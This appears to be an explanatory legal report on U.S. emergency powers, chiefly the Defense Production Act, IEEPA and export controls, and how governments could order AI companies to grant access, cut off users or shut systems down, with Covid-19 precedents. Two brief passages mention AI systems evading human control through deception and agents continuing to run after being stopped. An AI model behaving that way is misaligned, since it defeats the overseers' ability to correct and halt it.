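# Emergency powers over AI systems: what governments can order and whether they do

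## What emergency powers are and what they could require of an AI company

An emergency power is a legal power to act faster or further than ordinary law allows, meant for crises such as wars, epidemics and financial panics. Such powers let a government freeze foreign property, requisition supplies or tell a factory whose orders to fill first, without waiting for a new statute. Most of these laws are much older than the AI systems officials have begun to apply them to. Two American laws come up often in disputes over AI. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

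A government can have an emergency power without invoking it, which means formally relying on it in a legal order. Officials sometimes mention a power, or threaten to use it, and then issue no order. Governments can also respond to a crisis without declaring an emergency. In a survey of national responses to Covid-19 by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, 36% of the countries surveyed had declared a state of emergency by June 2020, while 58% had relied on legislation (cited in Pozen and Scheppele, 2020, *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*).

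### The parts of an emergency law

An emergency law has a trigger, the situation that must exist before anyone may use its powers. The trigger can be narrow, such as an invasion, or broad, such as a threat to public order. The law also names who decides that the trigger has occurred and lists the powers that become available after that decision. It sets checks, such as publication, reports to the legislature or court review, and usually includes a rule on expiry.

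Who can invoke emergency powers, and who can end them, may matter more than what the powers are. Justice Robert Jackson compared three European arrangements in his concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. In Weimar Germany the president could suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement, and governments used that power on more than 250 occasions in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that nobody reversed. In France only parliament could grant a "state of siege", and it could also end one. Britain fought both world wars under sweeping delegations to ministers, whom Parliament could dismiss. Jackson concluded that parliamentary control had made emergency powers compatible with freedom in Britain. Three countries are a small sample, and Weimar had other troubles, but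 the comparison shows that laws granting similar powers can differ in who can end their use.

### The National Emergencies Act

The U.S. Congress' *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the general procedure for using the special powers that other U.S. statutes give the president during a national emergency. The Act grants almost no powers itself. It doesn't define an emergency, so any limit on what counts as one has to come from the statute that grants the power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), for example, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country.

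The president makes the declaration, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Before the government can use any emergency powers, section 301 requires the president to specify which provisions of law it will use, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. If a president declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks carried out with AI and named only IEEPA, officials could not use a different emergency statute until another order named it.

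Under the Act, an emergency ends if the president proclaims its end, if Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it, or if its anniversary arrives and the president has not published a renewal notice in the preceding ninety days. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, and the president must report to Congress on what it has cost.

These checks are weaker than they look. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes in *National Emergencies Act* that the text suggests a vote every six months on whether to end an emergency, but that practice has differed. The 1976 Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. Congress changed the procedure after the Supreme Court ruled against such "legislative vetoes" in 1983, so a president can now veto a resolution that would end an emergency.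 In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about emergency tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only a veto-proof majority in Congress can restrain the president, and that the government maintained courts cannot review the declaration. Presidents renew many emergencies each year instead of letting them expire. Roberts added that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

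### Powers that need only an official's finding

Some of the powers that matter most for AI require no emergency declaration, only an official's finding. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, for example, the president may restrict imports of an article if the Secretary of Commerce investigates and reports that they threaten to impair national security.

The government can also use export controls, which restrict sending goods, software or technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to them. These are permanent law rather than crisis law, but the Commerce Department can use them to send a company an "is informed" letter, which has much the same effect on the company as an emergency order. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter imposes a licence requirement at once, with no public rulemaking.

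The National Emergencies Act does not apply to such a letter, so it needs no proclamation, six-month review or annual renewal. But powers that depend on a declaration are not always more strictly controlled than those that depend on a finding. Section 232, which depends on a finding, requires an investigation and a written report before the president can act, while a declaration under IEEPA requires neither.

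### What a government might want from an AI company

Most obviously, a government could demand use of a company's model, especially a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Customers normally reach such a model over the internet on the company's terms, but a government may want different terms. It may instead want the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy without the company. Rozenshtein points out that when customers use a model remotely, the weights never leave the developer's servers, so an order about weights and an order about access affect different people. A control on weights alone would mostly affect the developer's own foreign employees.

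A government might also seek an AI company's computing capacity, test results or staff. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviews the American statutes that might apply to each. The memo discusses a suggestion that the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to put its own needs ahead of other customers' at cloud providers in a crisis. A 2023 executive order relied on the DPA to make developers report the results of safety tests. Staff are the hardest to obtain by order. The DPA provisions listed in the memo allow agencies to hire outside civil-service rules and to keep a reserve of executives for emergencies, but people would have to volunteer, and no reserve unit was active when the Institute wrote. The Institute's short answer is that existing powers could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI.

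Orders to AI companies fall into three kinds, according to what the company has to do.

- An access order requires a company to supply its AI system, computing capacity or information to the government or to someone the government names. In February 2026 the US government gave the developer Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of its models. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the alternatives were a designation as a supply chain risk or compulsion under the DPA. The compulsion would have been an access order.

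- A cut-off order requires a company to withdraw an AI system from some or all users. On 12 June 2026, as the law firm note Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone.

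- A shutdown order requires someone to switch off an AI system or the data centre that runs it. Here the examples are texts and not events. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a South Korean statute that provides for "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 under the title AI Kill Switch Act.

Cut-offs and shutdowns are easy to confuse because the public sees the service stop in both cases. After a cut-off, the developer still has the model, can keep running it internally and can restore access quickly. A shutdown targets the computation itself, so it is the relevant order when the danger comes from what the system is doing rather than who is using it. It is also harder to carry out. Perez observes that when AI agents (systems that take actions through other software) are stopped at one point, their activity may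 continue elsewhere. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

### Two limits that American courts impose

A president needs legal authority to give such an order, and the leading case on that point is the steel seizure case of 1952. That April, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Truman had proclaimed a national emergency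 in December 1950 and cited it in the seizure order, but this did not make the seizure lawful, because no statute gave a president who had declared an emergency the power to seize the mills in this way.

Jackson's concurrence divided presidential power into three categories that lawyers still use. Power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome tends to depend on events. Power is "at its lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put Truman's order in this last group because Congress had laid down procedures for seizing industrial property and Truman had used none of them. The government said it had bypassed the seizure section of the DPA because it was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.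 Justice Tom Clark accepted that presidents have wide authority in a grave emergency, but thought they must follow any procedure Congress has prescribed for that kind of crisis.

The same analysis would apply to an order to seize a data centre or switch off a model on the president's own authority. Perez notes that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that a June 2026 executive order on frontier AI disclaims any power to require government clearance of new models. Under Jackson's scheme, a presidential order without statutory backing would therefore fall in the twilight zone at best. This gives officials a strong reason to look for a statute, even an old one, and argue that it covers AI.

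The major questions doctrine limits how broadly the executive can read a statute. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) says the doctrine requires the executive to show "clear congressional authorization" for action of extraordinary economic and political significance. Courts are more likely to apply it when the executive finds a new and transformative power in a long-standing statute. For example, the Supreme Court has refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt.

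In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which no president had done before. The statute allows the president to "regulate" importation, among other things, but does not mention tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that it does not authorise them. All six justices in the majority agreed, on an ordinary reading of the text, that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax and that Congress grants tariff powers expressly when it means to. Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, so that part of the opinion does not bind lower courts. Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary. Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought the statute authorised tariffs clearly enough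 to satisfy the doctrine.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which predates the ruling, argues that the government needs an explicit grant from Congress to restrict the publication of model weights, restrict access to models or classify AI research. Roberts's opinion supports that argument by rejecting any exception for emergency statutes, but otherwise helps it less than one might expect. The binding part concerns taxation, which an order to an AI company does not involve. Roberts also refused an exception for foreign affairs because the Constitution gives tariffs to Congress alone, and he left open whether one might apply to other powers that touch foreign relations. IEEPA's verbs include "prohibit" and "direct and compel", which describe an order to cut off foreign users far better than they describe a tax. An order to switch a model off for Americans would be harder to fit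 under IEEPA, which covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

Courts also take time. The tariffs stayed in force for about a year because the lower courts paused their own rulings during the appeals. Truman's seizure ended in under eight weeks, which is fast for litigation, but the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models ended within three weeks.

### When a power is unused despite need

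The number of emergency powers that nobody has invoked is little evidence by itself that governments fail to use them when needed, since most have gone unused because no emergency has called for them. Pozen and Scheppele use "executive underreach" to mean a national executive's far too limited response to a true threat, and they acknowledge that the term carries a negative judgment. A narrower test helps for judging one power in one episode. The power was unused despite need if the legal conditions for it were met, someone with standing asked for its use, and using it could plausibly have reduced the harm.

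Here, a person or organization has "standing" if they are responsible for dealing with the harm or directly exposed to it, such as a governor, a regulator, a legislative committee or a hospital that has run out of equipment. This differs from the courtroom meaning. The request matters because it shows that people saw the option at the time, not only in hindsight. Requiring one makes the test strict, so it will miss some real failures. For example, if only the developer knows that an AI system is dangerous, nobody else may know enough to ask.

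The steel dispute shows how the conditions work. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the president to seize a plant that had failed to fill a government order for defence goods. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the seizure statutes, so that power clearly fails the test. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 is a harder case. It allowed the president to seek an 80-day injunction against a strike that in his opinion would imperil national health or safety, and Truman clearly thought this strike dangerous. But the government argued that mediation had already delayed the strike by 99 days, longer than an injunction could have. That argument concerns whether another pause would have reduced the harm, which reasonable people could disagree about.

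Three other situations look superficially similar. Officials may not have needed a power because ordinary law or cooperation was enough. Perez recounts that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest, and officials issued no order. Officials may also have only threatened to use a power, as with the DPA in the February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic. A threat can get a government what it wants without leaving an order for a court to review. Or officials may have used the power late, after much of the harm had occurred. In an early Covid-19 study that Pozen and Scheppele cite, a model suggested that imposing social distancing and other control measures one week sooner would have avoided 54% of the deaths reported in the United States by 3 May 2020.

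## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order to report on AI models

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and decide who gets scarce goods. Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. Title VII defines the Act's terms, lets the government demand information, and allows competitors to cooperate if the government approves. In the policy brief *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, notes that Congress had steel and tanks in mind but concludes that the Act "applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI".

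Each of the three titles requires a finding, but the president does not have to declare an emergency first. Some findings are much harder to make than others.

### What counts as national defense

The powers in the Act serve "the national defense", so the definition of that term does much to limit when the government can use them, as a trigger does in other emergency laws. The definition covers military and energy production, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also covers preparing for disasters under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law, and protecting or restoring critical infrastructure.

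Congress added disaster preparedness to the list in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress added homeland security in 2009, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*, the rule that government buyers follow, still contains an older definition that omits it.

The Act's definition of national defense doesn't mention AI. A model that the armed forces use fits easily under military production. A chatbot for the public is a harder case, and the government would probably have to argue that controlling it protects critical infrastructure, for example by keeping a capable hacking tool away from people who might attack the power grid.

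Presidents of both parties have interpreted the Act's definition of national defense broadly. The Biden administration used the Act to pay for clean energy technology, over the objections of some members of Congress. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas transmission and storage were essential to national defense, and in October Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described new funding for a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets administrations subsidise the industries they favour. The text supports some of this, since the definition itself includes energy, and Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*,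 argues that the Act covers renewable energy too.

### Title I: priority and allocation

Title I contains the powers most likely to produce an access order. Section 101(a), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*, allows the president to require companies to perform certain contracts before any others if the president deems those contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To secure that priority, the president can also make a company accept such a contract, after finding the company capable of performing it. A government order that carries this priority is called a rated order.

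Section 101(a) also gives the president the power to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as seem necessary or appropriate for the same purpose. Until 1991 this power covered only materials and facilities. The addition of services matters for AI because companies sell most AI as a service over the internet. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so a rated order can cover a company's computers but not its researchers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 raised the separate question of whether the Act could be used to force a company to change a model.

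The government can use Title I without a declared emergency. Section 101(d) requires agencies to write rules for using it "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". The Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, by Baker's count, mostly for routine military purchases.

Section 101(b) sets a higher bar for controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs any other way without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. President Trump made these findings for medical supplies in March 2020. Rationing AI chips among all American buyers would require them, but a rated order for part of one company's computing capacity would not, since it doesn't control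 general distribution. It is less clear whether rationing cloud computing would require them, because section 101(b) mentions only materials and section 101(a) treats services as something different. However, the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary" to their use, so the government's opponents could argue that the limit applies.

The Commerce Department's regulations describe three forms an allocation can take. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, so the government could use one to keep computing power available. An allotment limits the quantity of a resource that anyone may use for a given purpose. A directive requires a company to take certain actions or refrain from them. A directive to refrain comes closest to a cut-off order, but it would be hard to justify, because the government would have to explain how keeping a model from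 its users helps supply something for the national defense. The regulations also treat allocation as a fallback for when rated orders are not enough.

Baker suggests the government might use Title I to secure general-purpose chips, access to cloud computing in a crisis, or electricity for server farms. The brief treats allocation as a tool for extreme situations, such as a war or another country's sudden and decisive lead in AI.

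### A rated order for computing capacity

Suppose an AI company runs 100,000 chips. It uses 50,000 to serve customers and 40,000 to train its next model, and keeps 10,000 in reserve. A federal agency with authority from the Commerce Department sends it a rated order for 25,000 chips for 90 days, starting in two months. That is 54 million chip-hours, or $108 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

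The order must give a delivery date, carry an authorised signature and state that the company has to follow the priorities regulation. It also carries either a DO rating, which puts it ahead of all unrated work, or a DX rating, which puts it ahead of DO orders as well.

*Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a company fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. For an emergency preparedness order, the agency can set a limit as short as six hours if a hazard has already occurred, or twelve if one is imminent. The agency can use these shorter limits without a presidential declaration, as long as the order includes the required statement and fast action is needed.

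The company must accept unless the regulation gives it a reason not to. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it has to reject that date but offer the earliest one it can meet. A clash with ordinary customers' work is not a valid reason. There are five grounds on which a company may choose to refuse:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
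- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself (the US government is exempt from this one).
- Accepting would violate another Commerce Department order or regulation under the DPA or related laws.

An AI company would probably rely on the second or third of these. If it sells access to models and has never rented out bare chips, it could say it doesn't supply what the agency ordered. That defence would be weaker if the company had rented 8,000 chips to a start-up the year before, because it would then have to accept rated orders at least up to that quantity. The agency could also get around the defence by ordering something the company does sell, such as a large volume of model use. The rules for both mandatory and optional rejection apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department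 can override them.

Suppose the company accepts. It can supply 10,000 chips from its reserve and has to find 15,000 more. Taking them from training would lengthen a 60-day run on 40,000 chips to about 96 days on 25,000. Taking them from customers would cut the capacity that serves them by 30%. The regulation requires the company to delay unrated work if that is the only way to meet the date, but lets it choose which work to delay. If 5,000 of the customers' chips were already filling an earlier DO order, a new DO order could not displace that order, but a DX order could. The company may not charge the agency more than it charges for comparable unrated orders.

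Many AI companies rent their computers from cloud providers. A rated order can include subcontracts and purchase orders, so its priority would pass down to the provider. The provider's other customers might then lose capacity because of an order to another company.

### Penalties and protection from liability

A company that wilfully disobeys Title I commits a crime under section 103 of the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial beside a $108 million order, though prison may weigh more with executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, which is probably the more serious threat to a large company. Baker notes that the Act has produced little litigation outside foreign investment cases. Most of the leading decisions date from the 1950s, so a company fighting an order about an AI model would find little modern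 case law to guide it.

Under Section 707 of the DPA, a customer whose service suffers cannot recover damages from a company for any act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Since refusing a lawful order risks prosecution, complying is safer than resisting.

In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives a company a defence in court but does not oblige the government to cover its costs. The manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed during the Vietnam War, had asked the government to reimburse them for settling veterans' claims.

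A company may be able to use the defence even if the government only made an informal request. In 1976 a federal appeals court considered late deliveries of aircraft to Eastern Air Lines by McDonnell Douglas, which had put military work first during the Vietnam War. It had done so partly because officials pressed it to, without issuing formal ratings. The court accepted that the Act could excuse such delays. Officials can also ask an AI company for capacity without issuing a formal order, and the company may still be able to use the Act against its customers' claims.

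### Title III: money

Title III offers incentives and does not compel anyone. Under it the government can make or guarantee loans, buy products or commit in advance to buying them, and pay subsidies. Baker suggests using it to build chip factories in the United States, or to guarantee purchases of labelled data for training military models.

Section 303 requires stricter findings than Title I. Before the government can buy or subsidise an item under this section, the president must personally determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that this form of support is the most cost-effective and practical way to meet the need. Actions that add up to more than $50 million for one shortfall also require an act of Congress.

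A declared emergency does make a difference here, because it allows the president to waive those requirements. Two orders from 2020, found in the notes to the U.S. Code, illustrate this. President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March. The order of 18 March, which applied Title I to medical supplies, cited the DPA but not the National Emergencies Act. The order of 27 March, which delegated Title III powers, cited both and waived many of the requirements for as long as the emergency lasted. Presidents can also waive the requirements without an emergency, by determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defense capability. The Congressional Research Service says that they have used this waiver "with some regularity", including for the energy determinations of April 2026.

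The government has recently begun to use Title III to buy shares. In July 2025 the rare earths producer MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which would make the department its largest shareholder. The Act doesn't mention shares, but if the practice stands, nothing obvious would prevent the government from buying a similar stake in an AI company.

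### Title VII: information and voluntary agreements

Section 705 allows the president to obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means, including by demanding reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before asking for information, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Confidential business information is kept secret unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

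The breadth of this power worried President George H. W. Bush. When he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that in peacetime the section "would intrude inappropriately" on people who own and work in businesses. The government had also made little use of the power for AI. When Baker wrote in 2021, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had not published a study of the American AI industry since 1994.

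Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements and joint plans, with the government's approval, that might otherwise expose them to antitrust claims. The president must first find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. This is a stronger finding than Title I requires, though neither requires a declaration. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the section for munitions during the war with Iran. The memo cited fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks that could limit the supply of missiles and other equipment, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Officials had been preparing the agreement for about nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. In principle the section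 could also protect AI companies that wanted to coordinate their security measures, if the president made the finding and approved the agreement.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first use of the Act to regulate AI developers. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, "in accordance with the Defense Production Act". The order cited the Act as a whole, but the government's power to demand reports comes from section 705, which the Commerce Department relied on when it later proposed a detailed rule.

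The reporting duty covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose serious risks to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

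Companies had to report on three subjects, "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and the steps the company had taken in response

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models.

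Until the Commerce Department set its own definitions, the order used numerical thresholds. A model counted if its developer had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum, and several weeks at realistic speeds. It would contain roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, measured by their standard 16-bit speed, as in the company example above. By outside estimates, no public model had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the threshold applied mostly to the next generation of models.

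In January 2024 the White House announced that the government had used the Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule under which companies above the thresholds would report every quarter and answer follow-up questions. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second.

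Critics objected that Congress wrote the Act to increase production, not to supervise the safety of commercial software. Section 705 does mention studies of industrial capacity, but these are usually surveys that a company answers once. The 2023 order created a continuing duty, and much of what it asked for concerned how a product behaves. The objection is serious, but the text of Section 705 gives the government a good reply. The section isn't limited to studies, and the armed forces need to know whether the models they may depend on are reliable and secure from theft. The Commerce Department made a similar argument for its proposed rule.

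A weaker objection was that no AI emergency existed. This may be a fair political complaint, but the Act does not require an emergency. The major questions doctrine is not an obvious obstacle either, since requiring reports from a handful of companies is a much smaller use of power than imposing a tariff on most imports. No court decided these points.

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and undo anything that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department never finalized its proposed rule.

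The revocation removed the instruction to the Commerce Department but left section 705 unchanged. While the Act remains in force, a president could issue the same demand again by executive order, without new legislation. The government could learn from the resulting reports that a company was training a dangerous model, but section 705 does not authorize it to stop the training.

### The 2026 proposals to rewrite the Act

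Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, in February 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. The Congressional Research Service says the bill would allow the president to invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. If so, it would turn the DPA into a conventional emergency law.

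The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), which applies only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. In section 101(a), the basis for rated orders and other allocations, it would delete only the words "or appropriate".

| | Current Act | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
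| Rated order or ordinary allocation | President deems it "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense | President deems it "necessary" |
| Control of general civilian distribution of a material | President makes the two findings on scarcity and hardship | The same findings, plus a declared national emergency, declared natural disaster or public health emergency; one-year limit, with one possible extension of up to 180 days |
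| Maximum fine under Title I | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The order for 25,000 chips would therefore still not require an emergency. Dropping "or appropriate" might help a company that sued, but the president would still decide whether the order was necessary, and courts are usually slow to second-guess such judgments on defence. The new condition would affect a government that wanted to ration AI chips across the whole economy, but it might not be hard to satisfy. One of the many emergencies still in force, declared in 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity from abroad, although the government would have to show that it was using the power to address that emergency.

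The bill would widen some of the government's powers. Agencies could waive regulations to speed up procurement of critical technologies subject to priorities and allocations. The definition of national defense would include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. For Title III, the bill would end the waivers and bar the government from buying shares that would bring its stake in a company to 15%. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study the effects of AI and other fields on activities essential to national defense.

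In June, Davidson offered the same Title I changes as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Gary Palmer, a Republican from Alabama, offered a rival amendment that would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 with no reforms (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The defense bill was still unfinished in mid-November, when Senator Tim Kaine said he expected Congress to settle it at the same time as defense spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

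### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five years and sometimes for much less. It has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past forty years: from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and in October and November 2025.

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text for a stopgap funding bill, changed that date to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the bill, H.R. 6500, on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extended. The Act did not lapse,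 and in the first week of December 2026 it is in force in its old form.

The DPA has only days left unless Congress acts again. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists the likely options for the wider set of deadlines on 11 December: a large package of spending bills, another short extension into early 2027, or a mixture of the two. Any of these could include a renewal of the DPA, with or without Davidson's changes.

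A lapse would suspend the power to issue new rated orders and allocations, the funding powers of Title III, and the section 705 power behind the 2023 reporting order. The liability protection and the provisions on voluntary agreements do not expire. The armed forces would keep some ability to put their orders first, because the priorities regulation also rests on the Selective Service Act and related laws. A civilian agency would have a much weaker basis for demanding computing capacity to deal with a cyberattack.

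## Covid-19: production orders and shared supercomputers

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best-documented test of how quickly an American government will order companies to produce what it needs. Hospitals were short of masks and ventilators, the DPA was in force, and auditors later counted agencies' orders. The pandemic is also the closest precedent for emergency access to computing, because companies, universities and government laboratories voluntarily lent their supercomputers to researchers.

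### Spring 2020

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the government's use of the Act several times. These are the main steps, most of which appear in GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020):

- 13 March: President Trump declared a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act and a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act.
- 18 March: Trump signed an order that let the health secretary use the DPA to set priorities for medical supplies. He said this was "just in case we need it", Good Morning America reported, and then wrote on Twitter that he would invoke the Act only in a "worst case scenario".
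- 23 March: Trump signed an order against hoarding and price gouging.
- 27 March: Trump told the health secretary to make General Motors (GM) accept orders for ventilators and put them first.
- 2 April: Trump signed a second memorandum on ventilators, to help other manufacturers get parts.
- 3 April: Trump issued a memorandum on keeping scarce protective equipment in the country. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a rule restricting exports a week later.
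- By the end of June: agencies had placed their first three priority ratings for vaccine supplies, a category that includes syringes and vials.

Trump formally invoked the Act in his order of 18 March, but the order only delegated powers to an official. No company had to do anything until an agency placed a rated order. On 23 March PolitiFact concluded that the government had not yet compelled anyone.

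Trump explained this reluctance at a briefing on 22 March. He compared using the Act to nationalisation in Venezuela, which was wrong because the Act lets the government require companies to accept contracts but doesn't transfer ownership of the companies (WUNC's *FACT CHECK*, 2020). He also objected that the government would be telling companies to make ventilators when "they don't even know what a ventilator is" (quoted in Citeline's *COVID-19*). Two days later he tweeted that he had not needed the Act "because no one has said NO!" (reprinted in Fortune, 2020).

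In a very short White House memorandum, *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company*, Trump told the health secretary to use "any and all authority available under the Act" to make the company accept, perform and prioritise contracts, and let the secretary decide how many ventilators to order. Trump had made the findings that section 101(b) requires nine days earlier.

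FEMA's export rule relied on the allocation power in Title I, which agencies use far less often than priority ratings. FEMA added exemptions on 21 April and extended the rule in August until the end of 2020. The rule came closest of the pandemic measures to a cut-off order, since it kept American products from foreign buyers. The argument for it was that a mask sent abroad was one fewer for American hospitals. That argument would be weaker for an AI model, because foreign users take up computing capacity but do not use up the model.

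### What the auditors counted

GAO's main review, *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021), counted 73 priority ratings for pandemic supplies by September 2021.

| Type of supply | Mar–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Sep 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies, such as masks and ventilators | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies, such as syringes and vials | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
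| Vaccines and treatments | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| Tests | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| All | 25 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 73 |

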